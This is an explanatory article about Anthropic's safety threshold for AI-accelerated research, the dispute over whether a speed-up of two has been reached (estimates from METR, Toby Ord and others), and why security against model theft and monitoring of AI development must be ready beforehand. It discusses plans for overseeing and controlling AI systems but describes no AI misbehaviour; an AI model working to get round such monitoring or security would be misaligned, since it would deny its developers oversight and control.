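Anthropic has tied some of its safety plans to the slope. As Rodriguez describes it, the company set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have security strong enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers from stealing its models, and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development.

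Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold is disputed. The company said in its August 2026 risk report that it had not, while METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's private indicators. Cotra, as quoted by Zvi, thought after reading METR's report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed it. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the public scores show a speed-up of only about 1.4. He argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Shlegeris replies that METR relied more on the redacted evidence.

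The answer also depends on what the company compares and what it counts:

- **The old pace.** Anthropic's progress in METR's baseline period, which began in March 2024, was already fast by historical standards. Measured against the seven-month horizon trend, a doubling time of 3.6 months is already a speed-up of 1.9.
- **The cause.** If only AI's help counts, METR's central estimates imply a speed-up of about 1.7 instead of 2.
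- **The period.** If the pace rises steadily from normal to double over a year, the company makes only one and a half years of progress in that year, even though it ends the year at twice the old speed.

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values on both sides of 2, so better statistics on the public scores probably wouldn't show whether the speed-up has reached 2. The gap between 1.97 and 2 also matters little for planning. If the speed-up doubled over the past year, it would take about a week to rise from 1.97 to 2 at that rate, while serious security improvements take months.

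Anthropic has since changed its position. According to Naam, the company said it would soon reach the threshold. Rodriguez reports that in the latest filing for its stock-market listing, the company says it has already crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models. Anthropic says it is evaluating the implications but has not said what it will do as a result.

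A threshold like this works as a warning only if the protections are ready when the company reaches it. If they take a year to build and the pace of progress doubles in that time, work on them has to start while the pace still looks normal. Outside checks would help, but Mother Jones notes that access for groups like METR still depends on company policy. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to its employees'.
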